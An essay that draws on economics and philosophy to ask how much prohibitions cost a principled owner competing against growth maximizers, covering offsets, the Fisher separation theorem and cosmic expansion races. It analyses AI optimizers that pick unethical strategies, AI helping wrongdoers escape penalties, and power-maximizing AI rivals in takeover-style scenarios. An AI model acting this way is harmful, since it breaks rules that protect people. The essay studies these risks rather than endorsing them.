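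Moving from one business to another takes time, and economists have a general reason to expect people to respond more to a change when they have longer to adjust. Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, explained it with a principle that the chemist Henry Le Chatelier stated for physical systems. A squeezed balloon shrinks more if its heat can escape than if insulation traps the heat. Similarly, if wages rise, a firm that can change only the size of its workforce will cut some jobs, and a firm that can also change how much land it uses will cut at least as many. This is true whether land replaces labour or makes it more productive.

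Samuelson's version of the principle concerned small changes in price, but a prohibition resembles a price so high that nobody would pay it. In *The LeChatelier Principle*, Milgrom and Roberts (1996) extended the result to large price changes and to many problems other than buying and selling. In *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle*, Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2025) proved that it holds for almost any cost of adjusting, including a fixed fee for any change. They assume that a smaller adjustment never costs more than a larger one in the same direction, and that the choices being adjusted tend to reinforce one another. They also show that a series of short-sighted managers would adjust in the same direction as one who planned ahead, though perhaps more slowly.

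These theorems are about how far behaviour changes, not how much the change costs. That the cost falls follows from a simpler argument: an owner that has had time to rearrange its business could have kept the old arrangement, so rearranging cannot leave it worse off. Suppose a firm's profit is

10x + 10y − x² − y² − 1.8xy

where x is the amount of dirty fuel it uses and y is the amount of a clean fuel that does nearly the same job. With no rule, the firm uses about 2.6 units of each and makes a profit of 26.3. If it bans dirty fuel while its order of clean fuel is fixed, its profit drops to 19.4. Once it can change the order, it buys 5 units of clean fuel and makes 25. The loss falls from 26% of profit to 5%.

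A growth maximizer also needs time to adjust when it acquires a new method that the principled owner's rule forbids. At first it can use the method only in factories designed for something else, and its profit from the method rises as it redesigns them. An owner that adopts a new rule can therefore expect the cost to fall as it adjusts, but when an old rule forbids a new method, the gap between the two owners' returns may widen for years.

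### Research into permitted substitutes

An owner who adjusts to a prohibition makes the best of existing methods, and research may add better ones. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) asked when a temporary push for clean technology is enough for it to outcompete dirty technology after the push ends.

In their model, firms make a single final good from clean and dirty inputs. Each scientist chooses one of the two sectors and, if successful, improves a machine there by a fixed proportion, so every advance builds on earlier ones. Scientists earn more in a sector with already good machines and a large market. They also earn more where the input sells for a higher price, which favours the less advanced sector.

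The balance of these incentives depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with the other. At an elasticity of 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty inputs reduces their use relative to clean ones by about 3%. When the elasticity is above 1, scientists prefer to work in the more advanced sector. Dirty technology starts ahead, so without intervention all of them work on it, its lead keeps growing, and the result is an environmental disaster.

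A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. While it lasts, only clean machines improve. Eventually they are good enough that scientists choose to work on them without a subsidy. The table shows what else is needed to prevent a disaster. The threshold of 1.5 follows from Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that a third of income goes to machines.

| Relation between clean and dirty technology | Intervention needed | Long-run growth |
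|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes (elasticity of 1.5 or more) | Temporary | Continues |
| Weak substitutes (between 1 and 1.5) | Permanent | Continues |
| Complements (below 1) | Permanent | Has to stop |
| Research can only make existing machines less dirty | Permanent | Slower |

The result in the first row also holds only if the environment starts in good enough condition. With weak substitutes, scientists still switch to clean research after a temporary subsidy, but the output of dirty inputs keeps growing, so a tax on them has to stay in place. The economy can still grow as fast in the long run as clean technology improves, so a permanent rule need not cause a loss that keeps compounding.

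An owner that refuses to use any dirty input can produce only if the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is above 1. Its disadvantage then fades as clean technology improves relative to dirty technology.

The last row of the table comes from a variant of the model with no separate clean technology, where scientists can make machines either more productive or less polluting. Research on pollution needs support forever in this variant, and it lowers the growth rate because it takes scientists away from work on productivity. An owner that spends its research budget on filters that make coal plants cleaner, instead of on solar panels that replace them, may therefore be choosing a compounding loss when a one-time loss was possible.

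#### The slow years

Even when temporary support is enough, the switch slows growth while clean machines catch up. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown by how long the economy needs, after the switch, to achieve the growth it would otherwise have had in one period (five years in their numerical example). If dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, their formula gives about 12 years at an elasticity of 3 and 34 years at an elasticity of 10. If they are four times as good, it gives about 24 and 70 years. Delaying the switch makes the slowdown longer because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime.

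The slow period is longer when clean and dirty inputs are closer substitutes, because the economy then relies almost entirely on the better input, and improving the worse one does little good until it has nearly caught up. But close substitutes also imply a smaller technological gap to begin with. Some people already use clean fuel, and hardly any would if it could easily replace dirty fuel but were far worse. When Acemoglu and colleagues fitted the model to world energy use, the best policy with an elasticity of 10 moved 90% of input production to the clean sector within 30 years. With an elasticity of 3, it took more than a century, even though all research switched immediately.

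#### An owner with rivals

A government in the model can redirect every scientist, but an owner in a contest can redirect only those it employs. In the numerical example, a sector improves by 2% a year if all the scientists work in it. An owner that employed 90% of them could improve clean machines by 1.8% a year while its rival improved dirty ones by 0.2%, and would overcome a twofold dirty lead in about 45 years. An owner with only 10% of the scientists would see the dirty lead widen every year. Research is therefore a good remedy for an owner that is already well ahead, but a poor one for an owner that is behind unless others are also working on clean technology.

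Once clean machines are better, the growth maximizer will want them too. The principled owner still bears a one-time loss from the slow years, which the growth maximizer avoided, but it stops falling further behind. An earlier version of *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* includes a two-country model in which environmental regulation in the North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster, if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. That is encouraging for an owner whose rivals will never share its principles.

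Research offers less help with prohibitions on acts meant to harm or frighten a rival, such as a surprise attack or a threat of plague. A solar farm can replace a coal plant because both produce electricity. A thief who wants computer chips could buy or make them instead, and cheaper manufacturing would narrow the advantage of stealing them. But a harmless substitute for an attack or a threat would defeat its purpose, so the best an owner can do is work on defences.

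### Whether better search helps

A more capable AI system can examine more options, so it will find more forbidden methods as well as permitted ones that nobody had thought of. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) analysed an AI that searches a large set of strategies for the highest apparent return without knowing which ones are unethical. They call a strategy unethical if customers, regulators or others might later punish its use with fines, compensation claims or boycotts.

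In the model, unethical strategies are a small fraction of the set, but their apparent returns are somewhat higher on average, more variable, or both. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare), either difference is enough to make the probability that the strategy with the highest apparent return is unethical approach 100% as the number of strategies grows. This is true however small the unethical fraction is.

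If extreme returns are more common, the probability settles at a lower level. For example, if the chance of a return above x falls as 1/x⁷ and unethical returns are 5% more variable than ethical ones, the odds of an unethical choice are multiplied by about 1.4. If unethical returns are 50% more variable, the odds are multiplied by about 17. If 5% of the strategies are unethical, the AI would pick one about 7% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second.

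This is a serious warning to anyone who gives an AI a target without stating the rules. A principled owner has stated them, and needs to know how much better the best forbidden option does than the best permitted one. How often a forbidden option comes first doesn't show this, because it may win by only a hundredth of a point.

Suppose there are ten permitted options for every forbidden one, and permitted returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. In the first version, forbidden options return 0.5 points more on average. In the second, they have the same average return but a standard deviation 20% larger. With 1,000 permitted options, the best permitted one beats the best forbidden one by about 0.23 points on average in both versions, because there are more permitted options. With a million, the best forbidden option leads by 0.02 points in the first version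 and 0.40 in the second. As the number of options grows further, its average lead never exceeds 0.5 points in the first version, but in the second it grows without limit, though very slowly.

Better search therefore widens the gap most where breaking a rule makes extraordinary profits possible, as fraud might. It widens the gap much less where breaking the rule saves a steady amount on every project. Beale and colleagues remark that one could presumably tweak any ethical strategy slightly to make it more profitable but unethical. If so, some gap will always remain, though it may be small.

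Another reason not to read the model as a forecast of how principled owners will fare is that, on its simplest assumptions, unethical strategies appear more profitable only because the AI has failed to foresee the penalties. A growth maximizer that chose them would on average lose the extra profit later, like the Western banks that had to pay $276 billion for various kinds of misconduct. Unethical strategies are actually more profitable only to the extent that wrongdoers escape punishment, and a more capable AI might be better at helping them escape.

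Search can also make rules easier to keep. Beale and colleagues suggest ranking a large sample of strategies by apparent return and having people inspect only those at the top, where unethical strategies tend to be concentrated. A principled owner could use the same list to decide where to look for substitutes, since giving up the forbidden strategies at the top lowers its return the most.

If returns have an upper limit, as the laws of physics might impose on power plants, a wide enough search will bring both owners close to the best return their rules allow. The gap between their returns then settles at the difference between the two limits. If the best possible clean plant is as good as the best possible dirty one, the prohibition eventually adds no further cost. If the clean plant is even slightly worse, and no other investment makes up the difference, further research will not stop the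 loss from compounding.

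## Theory: which values can be kept apart from earning

A value is separable if its holder can serve it with money it has already made, without changing how it makes that money. Supporting a hospital is separable because an owner can decide how much to give after earning the money. An owner whose values are all separable can use the same methods as its most ruthless rival, then choose how much to give up and when. Other values, such as not polluting, restrict how the owner earns money, so their cost depends on how much the restricted methods would earn.

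### Two owners and one orchard

Suppose two owners have identical pieces of land and can borrow or lend at 10%. A quarry on the land would earn 60 this year and 55 next year. An orchard would earn 20 this year and 110 next year. Dividing next year's earnings by 1.1 gives the quarry a present value of 110 and the orchard 120.

One owner wants to spend 60 on famine relief this year. The quarry would supply exactly that, but the owner does better to plant the orchard and borrow 40. After repaying 44 next year, it has 66 left, compared with 55 from the quarry. The other owner wants to spend nothing until next year. It also plants the orchard, lends out the 20 it earns in the first year, and ends up with 132, compared with 121 from the quarry. Both owners therefore choose the orchard, even though they want to spend at different times.

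Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem. Lecture notes by Parks and Zivot divide an investor's problem into two steps. The investor first chooses the investment that maximizes wealth, a choice that does not depend on the investor's preferences, and then decides when to consume. In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) used the example of a landowner who can mine, farm or plant a forest. At an interest rate of 5%, the mine is worth $9,110, the farm $9,000 and the forest $8,820. The mine runs out after ten years, but even a landowner who wants a steady income forever should choose it. By lending part of the early earnings, the landowner can draw $455.50 a year indefinitely, while the farm would pay $450.

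Even when the theorem holds, the owner that paid for famine relief has half as much next year as the other owner. But it avoids the extra loss of choosing a worse investment in order to help sooner.

### What breaks the separation

Fisher assumed that owners can borrow and lend as much as they like, at one interest rate and without risk, and he called this assumption "a violent one". Without loans, the owner that wants to relieve the famine has to dig the quarry. Fisher described people who are "land poor". Someone whose whole fortune is in young forests, and who cannot borrow against them, must sell some of the land or starve.

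Loans may also be available but expensive. Jack Hirshleifer concluded in 1958 that choosing by present value fails when people borrow at one rate and lend at another, as Puu and Ruiz recount in *Investment decisions reconsidered*. If our first owner had to pay 40% on its loan, the orchard would leave it with 54 next year and the quarry with 55, so it would choose the quarry, while the other owner would still plant the orchard. At 20% both would plant the orchard, so a moderate difference between the two rates may not change the choice.

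An owner's size matters too. Fisher assumed that each borrower is too small to affect the interest rate, and pointed out that society as a whole cannot borrow, because there is nobody outside it to trade with. An owner with nearly all the world's capital would be in much the same position. To feed people this year, it would have to use land and machines to produce food this year, regardless of what that land and those machines could have earned in other uses.

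Better banks could fix some of these problems, but they could not help an owner whose prohibition excludes the best investment. Suppose the orchard needs a pesticide that poisons a river. A loan changes when the owner receives its money, but the orchard would still poison the river. An owner that refuses to poison rivers will dig the quarry instead and give up 10 in present value, however good its credit is.

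### Companies that earn and shareholders who give

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued for a similar separation between companies and their owners. He wrote that an executive works for the shareholders, who generally want to make as much money as possible. In his view, an executive who reduces pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending the shareholders' money, which they could have spent on any cause they liked. Friedman compared this to a tax imposed by someone with no authority to tax. He also doubted that such spending could last, since customers and employees may move to "less scrupulous" firms. He did not object to an individual proprietor doing the same, because the proprietor's money is his own.

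Friedman's ideal company obeys the law and "ethical custom" and competes without deception or fraud, even where fraud would be profitable, so it does not maximize growth. The company itself must follow these prohibitions. But Friedman treated any effort to limit pollution beyond what they require as a form of spending, which the company could leave to its shareholders.

### Damage that costs more to undo than to avoid

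Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Friedman about charity, since shareholders can give money away just as effectively as a company can. But a company often produces profit and damage together, and its shareholders may be unable to undo the damage. Friedman's argument would require that shareholders could pay to undo the damage from every oil-drilling project. Hart and Zingales also mention Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, which killers have used in mass shootings. Shareholders who spent the profits on gun control might achieve less than Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

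Suppose an owner with capital of 1,000 can earn 70 a year from a clean process or 80 from a dirty one, and the damage from the dirty process costs 30 a year to repair. If the owner pollutes and repairs the damage, it ends up 20 a year worse off than with the clean process. If repairs cost only 4, it would end up 6 better off. The table compares these choices for an owner that starts with nine times the wealth of a rival that pollutes, repairs nothing and grows at 8%.

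| What the owner does every year | Growth rate | How long its lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pollutes and pays 4 for repairs | 7.6% | 550 years |
| Uses the clean process | 7% | 220 years |
| Pollutes and pays 30 for repairs | 5% | 73 years |

An owner that cares only about the final state of the river can choose the cheaper of repair and prevention, so it never loses more than 10 a year on this capital. An owner with a strict prohibition loses 10 even when repairs would cost 4.

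The shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model weigh harm against profit, whereas a side constraint rules out the harm however large the profit. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean process if the profit lost is less than the damage multiplied by that weight. In one of their examples, the dirty process earns $150 and does $60 of damage, while the clean one earns $100 and does none. A shareholder will vote for the clean process only if the weight is above 5/6. In the river example, if the damage to the people downstream is 30, any weight above a third is enough.

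#### Selling the company

Even if most shareholders would vote for the clean process, the company may not keep it. Suppose the company in the $150 example is clean, and therefore worth $100. A buyer who cares only about money offers $120 for all the shares and announces that anyone who holds out will later have to accept the equivalent of $110. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they all sell. The buyer switches to the dirty process and gains $30. A principled buyer would lose money doing the reverse, because it would pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once clean.

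Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". They note that American law now makes such offers difficult, and they recommend letting shareholders vote on company policy, since a vote can go either way. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) reports that shareholders had begun pressing companies on social and environmental issues far more often, sometimes in ways that might lower market value. Amoral drift means that a group can lose a prohibition by selling a company, even if most members support the prohibition. Their charitable plans are safer, since they can carry them out with the proceeds.

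#### When prices fall

Hart and Zingales also question the common claim that competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a company can make 100 units, at a cost of 6 each with a dirty process or 8 with a clean one. If the price is 10, the dirty process earns 400 and the clean one 200. If dirty competitors push the price down to 7, the dirty process earns 100, and a clean company would do best to close and earn nothing. Rejecting the dirty process now costs shareholders 100 rather than 200, so they should be more willing to vote against it.

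The calculation is correct for shareholders who compare their lost profit with a fixed amount of damage. But it doesn't help an owner trying to keep up with a rival, because the prohibition takes half of the owner's profit at the higher price and all of it at the lower price.

### Scruples and the majority

The strategy-stealing assumption relies on much the same separation as Friedman's argument. Christiano stated the assumption in terms of "flexible influence" over the future, which people can later use for whatever they want. In the comments on his essay, he gave the example that someone might ask an AI system to make money and to make sure that they remain in control of it. The AI system corresponds to Friedman's company, and the user to the shareholder.

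Wei Dai replied that matching an unaligned AI's influence is a sensible aim only if it gets people most of what they really want, which it may not if they need something soon. The aim also fails people who want to have behaved decently all along, because an owner that builds hospitals with stolen money has still stolen it.

In discussing people's "other preferences", Christiano likewise treated saving less as a one-time disadvantage, but suggested that a majority with strong scruples about how to acquire resources might have to protect those scruples by suppressing anyone who lacked them. Suppression would replace the gap in returns with the cost of enforcement. In the river example, the rival earns an extra 10 a year on every 1,000 of capital by polluting, so a fine of slightly more than 10 would remove its reason to pollute if the fine were sure to be imposed. If inspectors and courts cost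 the principled majority 0.02% of its wealth each year, its 9-to-1 lead would last about 11,000 years instead of 220.

Agreement may be hard to reach, however. If the majority consists of many owners, each would prefer the others to pay for the inspectors, just as each principled investor would prefer somebody else to buy the dirty company and clean it up. They also have to act while they are still a majority. Their own principles may also forbid what suppression requires, especially if it means attacking a foreign state that refuses to stop rather than fining a polluter under a law that everybody accepts.

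Christiano expects scruples to matter little in practice. This seems reasonable where owners earn money by ordinary production and are all subject to the same courts. It is less convincing where violations are hard to detect or the offender is beyond the law. It also depends on how many scruples people could satisfy by paying for the harm afterwards, and people disagree about whether such payment is enough even for pollution.

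### Cleaning up later

An owner might repair the river later. If it saves the extra 10 from one year of pollution and invests it cleanly at 7%, it will have the 30 it needs for repairs after about 16 years. If it waits longer, it will come out ahead of an owner that never polluted. But this works only if the repair bill stays at 30. If the poison spreads and the bill rises by 7% a year, waiting gains nothing. In either case, people downstream drink the polluted water until the river is repaired.

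Carbon dioxide does harm for a very long time. Tank argues in *Offsetting and Past Emissions* that people therefore have a duty to bring their emissions to net zero over their whole lives, not merely from now on. Nearly everyone would have to spend some years removing more than they emit. On this view, an owner that pollutes now and stops later would still have to remove what it had emitted.

Offsetting one's emissions means removing an equal amount of greenhouse gas or preventing someone else from emitting it. This can look cheap. According to *Carbon Offsetting* (Baras 2022), an average American emits more than 14 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year and could offset it for $210, or about $15 a ton. Baras rejects the idea that emitting and then offsetting is morally the same as not emitting.

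### Whether an offset satisfies a prohibition

An offset might prevent the harm, compensate the victim or help somebody else. *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (John, Askell and Wilkinson) illustrates this with a man who drops a brick over a woman's foot. He can catch it in time, pay her hospital bill after it breaks a bone, or donate money to protect bricklayers' feet. They argue that dropping the brick is permissible only if he catches it. He owes her the hospital bill, but he has still wronged her if he pays it.

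John and colleagues argue that carbon offsets are unlike catching the brick, even though the total amount of gas in the air does not rise. The weather is chaotic, so emitting gas over the Atlantic and trapping the same amount in the Congo Basin will change which storms occur decades later, and where. Some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and others will be saved. John and colleagues compare the person who offsets a flight to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family inside and then pays for fire safety in other people's homes.

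One reply is that the risk an action imposes on each person is what matters, and a carbon offset returns everyone's risk to its earlier level. John and colleagues answer with the case of a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd, then throws the crowd a bulletproof vest. She has acted wrongly even though nobody's risk has increased overall.

They also give a more general argument, which uses a series of wrongs, from a holiday flight to the arson, each only negligibly worse than the one before. If a donation can excuse one of them, it would be arbitrary to deny that some larger donation can excuse the next. Repeating this step, we would have to conclude that some donation excuses the arson. The argument has the same form as the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, so readers who accept a vague boundary there may accept one here too.

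*Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) defends some offsets by changing the prohibition. In its main example, a stranger is about to receive an electric shock that will hurt more the more weight there is on a scale. Adding a one-pound weight and removing another leaves the shock unchanged, and this seems permissible. Deigan therefore proposes replacing the rule against doing harm with a rule against making any harm worse on balance. Under this rule, an owner may pollute, provided it offsets the pollution in full.

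That turns a prohibition into a spending goal, but only for certain harms. Someone who stops an attacker from shocking the stranger, and then gives the stranger an identical shock, still violates Deigan's rule, because the rescuer caused all of the second shock. Similarly, an owner could not offset a theft by preventing another. Deigan leaves open whether carbon offsets qualify. They may not if an emission causes a new storm and the offset prevents a different one.

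How an owner offsets pollution may also matter. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity hold that removing pollution often makes a risky act permissible, while preventing someone else's pollution typically does not. Berkey doubts this in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* (2024). If Barry and Cullity are right, an owner cannot just buy the cheapest offset.

An owner that accepts offsets may lose less each year, but the loss still compounds if its emissions grow with its factories. It may also ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere. According to the philosopher Orri Stefánsson, offsetting a lifetime of emissions adds at most seven years to people's total life expectancy, while a malaria charity could expect to save at least one child's life with the same money. An owner that treats pollution purely as a spending problem would therefore give to the malaria charity and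 keep polluting. To avoid that conclusion, it has to believe it owes something to the particular people it harms.

### Theft, work and sentient machines

Compensation doesn't make a prohibition on theft separable either, unless the owner accepts a liability rule like the one Nozick allowed for some violations. Suppose an owner takes a competitor's computer chips, earns 20 with them in a year, and then returns them with a payment of 5 that fully covers the competitor's loss. Under a liability rule, it can keep the remaining 15. An owner that believes the theft is wrong even with the payment has to forgo the 15 every year the opportunity arises.

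Treating workers well involves both spending and restrictions on production. An owner can pay part of their wages later, for instance as a pension, but cannot go back and make last year's work safer or less humiliating. Hart and Zingales doubt that a government could easily write a regulation requiring companies to treat workers with dignity, so the majority might have trouble enforcing this scruple on everyone. Some good treatment pays for itself. Friedman observed that a large employer that provides amenities for the town may attract better workers and suffer less pilferage and sabotage, so a growth maximizer would provide them too. But if a humane pace of work reduced an owner's return from 20% to 19%, the loss would compound.

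If AI systems could suffer and did most of the work, they would raise the same problem on a larger scale. An owner could run them harshly to win the competition, then create other systems and treat those generously. The later generosity would not help the systems it had mistreated, just as the arsonist's donation did not help the family in the house.

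## Thought experiments about postponing welfare until competition ends

An owner with separable values can put off spending on them, and the longer it waits, the less it falls behind. Several writers have imagined an extreme case, a contest for the whole universe in which an owner might have to wait billions of years. This case simplifies the problem because there are no courts, customers or taxes, and success depends only on how fast a competitor expands and whether it can keep what it takes.

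### Only the fastest stay in front

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who land a "seed" at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land claims the whole oasis. The colonists' values vary, and the process runs for many generations.

If the leading colonists could keep pace with the front and still grow in number from one oasis to the next, some of them could trade a little of that growth for speed, pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until there is no growth left to trade, when an average of one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. A colony that spent anything on a concert hall would launch fewer seeds, and its descendants would fall behind. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling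 and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry in a scenario set on Earth. He imagines human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves at will. Some, which he calls eudaemonic agents, keep their hobbies and friendships. Others work without pause, or hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules until perhaps nobody conscious is left. Eudaemonic agents may lose everything they own to these rivals, or they may survive in undiminished numbers with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would be a disaster too, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Some eudaemonic agents might stay competitive, but only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed".

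### Expand first, spend later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argued that suppressing those inclinations for a while would be enough. In his thought experiment, two civilizations start near each other at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, while the Locusts maximize growth for its own sake. The Eudaimonians expand almost as fast as they can until they reach the farthest galaxies within range, and only then start spending on welfare.

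The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry an instruction to pursue welfare once competition ends. But a probe already needs an AI system, star charts and a library of technology, so the instruction might add only a billionth to its data. If data storage is a thousandth of the probe's mass, the instruction adds a trillionth to that mass. Shulman supposes that this slows the probe by about a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts and arrive less than four days after them. The instruction need not describe a good life, since it could be to obey orders sent later.

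If both fleets kept to a perfect timetable, a fleet four days behind would lose every galaxy. Shulman argues that chance matters far more, because stars are unevenly spaced and meteorites destroy some probes. If chance puts one fleet or the other about a year ahead over each million light-years, these gaps partly cancel and add up to about 100 years over 10 billion light-years, so a four-day handicap hardly affects who arrives first.

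The handicap grows in proportion to distance, however, while the random gap grows only as the square root of distance. With these figures, the handicap would catch up with the random gap after a billion billion light-years, and in an endless universe the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians. In our universe, distant galaxies are receding and those more than some billions of light-years away can never be reached, so the race ends long before a handicap of a trillionth can matter.

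Shulman also expected the instruction to stay intact during the journey. Animals mutate, but computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors. The Eudaimonians would still burn resources for speed as long as this increased the amount that eventually went to good lives. They would stop as unclaimed galaxies ran out and extra speed gained them less.

Hanson replied in the comments that a group with a large share of the original frontier could indeed end up with a large share of whatever remained unburned, but it would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, which would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

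Hanson also pointed to his earlier chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), in which colonists at the front allow themselves few luxuries. But a lineage can occasionally divert a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind the front and still stay competitive for a long time. Competition selects against this only weakly, because colonists there have little chance of catching up anyway. Those who stay behind can develop their oases, resettle deserted ones nearby and repel invaders, so their habits determine what most of the settled universe is like. Hanson expects those habits to be somewhat arbitrary, so the oases would have hospitals only if someone had planned for them.

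### What speed costs

Shulman's argument shows that wanting a good world after a competition ends need not put anyone at a disadvantage during it. A thought experiment cannot determine how large a share the Eudaimonians would win, because that depends on physics.

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) works out some of the physics for a civilization with mature technology. Suppose the civilization makes a fraction f of its stock of matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. If the conversion is perfect, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The last column below ignores the expansion of the universe.

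| Share of the stock burned | Speed, as a share of light speed | Delay behind a light signal over 10 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 1.5 billion years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 50 million years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 500,000 years |
| 99.9% | 99.99995% | 5,000 years |

Burning 99% of the launch stock instead of 90% adds only half a percentage point to the probes' speed, but they arrive nearly 50 million years sooner. If the first civilization to arrive keeps everything, one that holds back a tenth of its stock will lose to one that holds back a hundredth.

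Two of Sandberg's other results make this less worrying. First, dust and radiation would destroy a probe that went too fast. A cubical probe one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, so burning more than about 92% of the stock would not help unless engineers redesigned the probe. Second, a fast launch needs only a small initial stock. The mass of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. The Eudaimonians could burn nearly all of that solar system and still have the rest of the universe to live in.

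Sandberg names two exceptions. Civilizations might need huge numbers of probes if most fail on the way, and rivals that have reached the speed limit might keep launching extra probes to improve their odds. A small model from an online debate about strategy-stealing shows how much such a contest could consume. Two players each own half a galaxy, and they win shares of a second galaxy in proportion to what they burn. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each burns half of what it owns.

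Suppose we replace one of them with a Locust that burns everything. The other player's best option is to burn 41% of its half, which wins it only 29% of the second galaxy. Counting what it kept, it ends up with 0.59 of a galaxy, and the Locust has 0.71. If it burned everything too, it would win half of the second galaxy but have only that 0.5 of a galaxy left. An owner that wants resources for some purpose cannot fully match a rival that doesn't mind wasting them, so Shulman's near-equality depends on a limit on how much burning can gain.

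### What postponement cannot answer

Carlsmith's July 2025 talk starts from such rivals. A Locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would agree to a truce, because it needs matter to make them, but Locusts would refuse because they want to burn resources to expand. Postponing welfare is a good response to Locusts if Sandberg is right that fast expansion takes few resources, and a partial one otherwise.

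Carlsmith admits it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the rival from all possible value systems, since nobody has to build a Locust. But he suspects that competition pushes agents toward Locust-like values, because those that come to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage. He also later regretted the word "locust", which makes these beings sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

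Prohibitions can't be postponed the way welfare spending can. A probe can carry an instruction to build hospitals after the race, but a civilization that lies until the race ends has already broken its rule against lying. A principled civilization therefore has to keep its rules while it is racing, and even a slight slowdown could make it lose. If a rule slowed its probes by one part in a hundred million, they would fall 100 years behind over 10 billion light-years. That is as large as the random gap in the earlier example, so they would arrive first only about one time in six. A rule that slowed them by 1% would put them 100 million years behind, and they would lose almost everything.

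Some rules might put a civilization at a serious disadvantage without slowing it down. In Sandberg's analysis, if two groups start from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target. The weaker group's best chance is surprise, such as a secret early launch, and a small civilization that refuses to deceive anyone gives up much of that chance.

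In Carlsmith's third case, the winning strategy itself involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An owner that wants to maximize happiness minus suffering might accept a cruel race for the sake of what comes after it. One commenter on Shulman's argument asked whether the probes might suffer. Shulman replied that they would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so any suffering on board would be small compared with the happiness they later made possible. An owner with a side constraint against cruelty would still have to refuse the strategy.

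If postponement fails, the remaining option is to restrain the competition. Carlsmith considers bans on creating power maximizers and limits on growth, weapons and space settlement, and compares these to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could restrain competition. A singleton could tax the hard-driving agents and subsidize the eudaemonic ones, whereas a smaller power that tried this would lose to neighbours that did not. Both writers see danger in such control. Bostrom notes that a singleton might become a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime, a risk that an owner would have to weigh against the harm of losing.

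### How bad a world of power maximizers would be

How bad it would be to lose depends on what the winners are like, and Carlsmith is less sure than most writers that their world would be worthless. Power maximizers would have to build spaceships and outwit other intelligent beings, so they would probably not be a mindless goo. Any mind that can model itself and its surroundings might be conscious, in which case their world would at least contain experience. It might also be varied, with many strategies competing as species do, rather than a single design repeated forever.

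Carlsmith is more doubtful about the rest. Kindness to the weak may not help in competition, even if cooperation does. He objects to the view that whatever works well is beautiful, since missiles are not very beautiful. War would also continue. He suggests that people might feel about such a world much as they now feel about nature, which some admire and others find horrifying. Hanson's 2008 chapter is a little more cheerful and allows that frontier colonists could find nobility and happiness in hard lives.

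Bostrom describes the opposite possibility, a society with great wealth and technology in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits. The disagreement is largely about whether a mind can be highly competent without being conscious, which nobody knows. Carlsmith concludes that a terrible outcome is likely enough to rule out letting the competition run unchecked.

### People who cannot wait

Shulman's Eudaimonians start with nobody to feed, but an owner on Earth has billions of people to consider. Feeding them need not delay the race, because launching takes so few resources that a rich owner could do both at once. A delay would be dangerous, though. Sandberg calculates that a fleet leaving a year late must travel about a billionth faster than its rival to catch up over a billion light-years. It can never catch up if the rival is already travelling at the speed limit.

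A poorer owner may have to choose between spending on welfare and winning, and early spending can hurt its chances the most. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources takes 240 years to reach a destination 200 light-years away. A second group has only enough to get there in 361 years. But if it gathers resources from nearby stars for 7 to 40 years, it can launch a much faster fleet and arrive first, after as little as 214 years. If it spent those resources on welfare as they came in, it would lose the race.

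The welfare bill may also grow. Bostrom points out that minds running on computers could double their numbers within days. If each copy were entitled to a minimum income, the programme would soon go bankrupt, because even a civilization expanding at the speed of light cannot gain territory exponentially. An owner can therefore afford to support the people who already exist, but not everyone they might choose to create.

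People are also fragile and need air, food and mild temperatures, so an owner that cares about them has to protect cities and farms that an unaligned AI doesn't need. Christiano mentions the extreme option of storing people and reviving them once the danger has passed.

Storage would make human safety much more like a separable value, since a vault is easier to defend than a city. But most people could not accept postponement this extreme, because they would give up their current lives and any say in what happens for a promise that the eventual winner would wake them. The technology also does not exist, and a rival could still threaten the vault.

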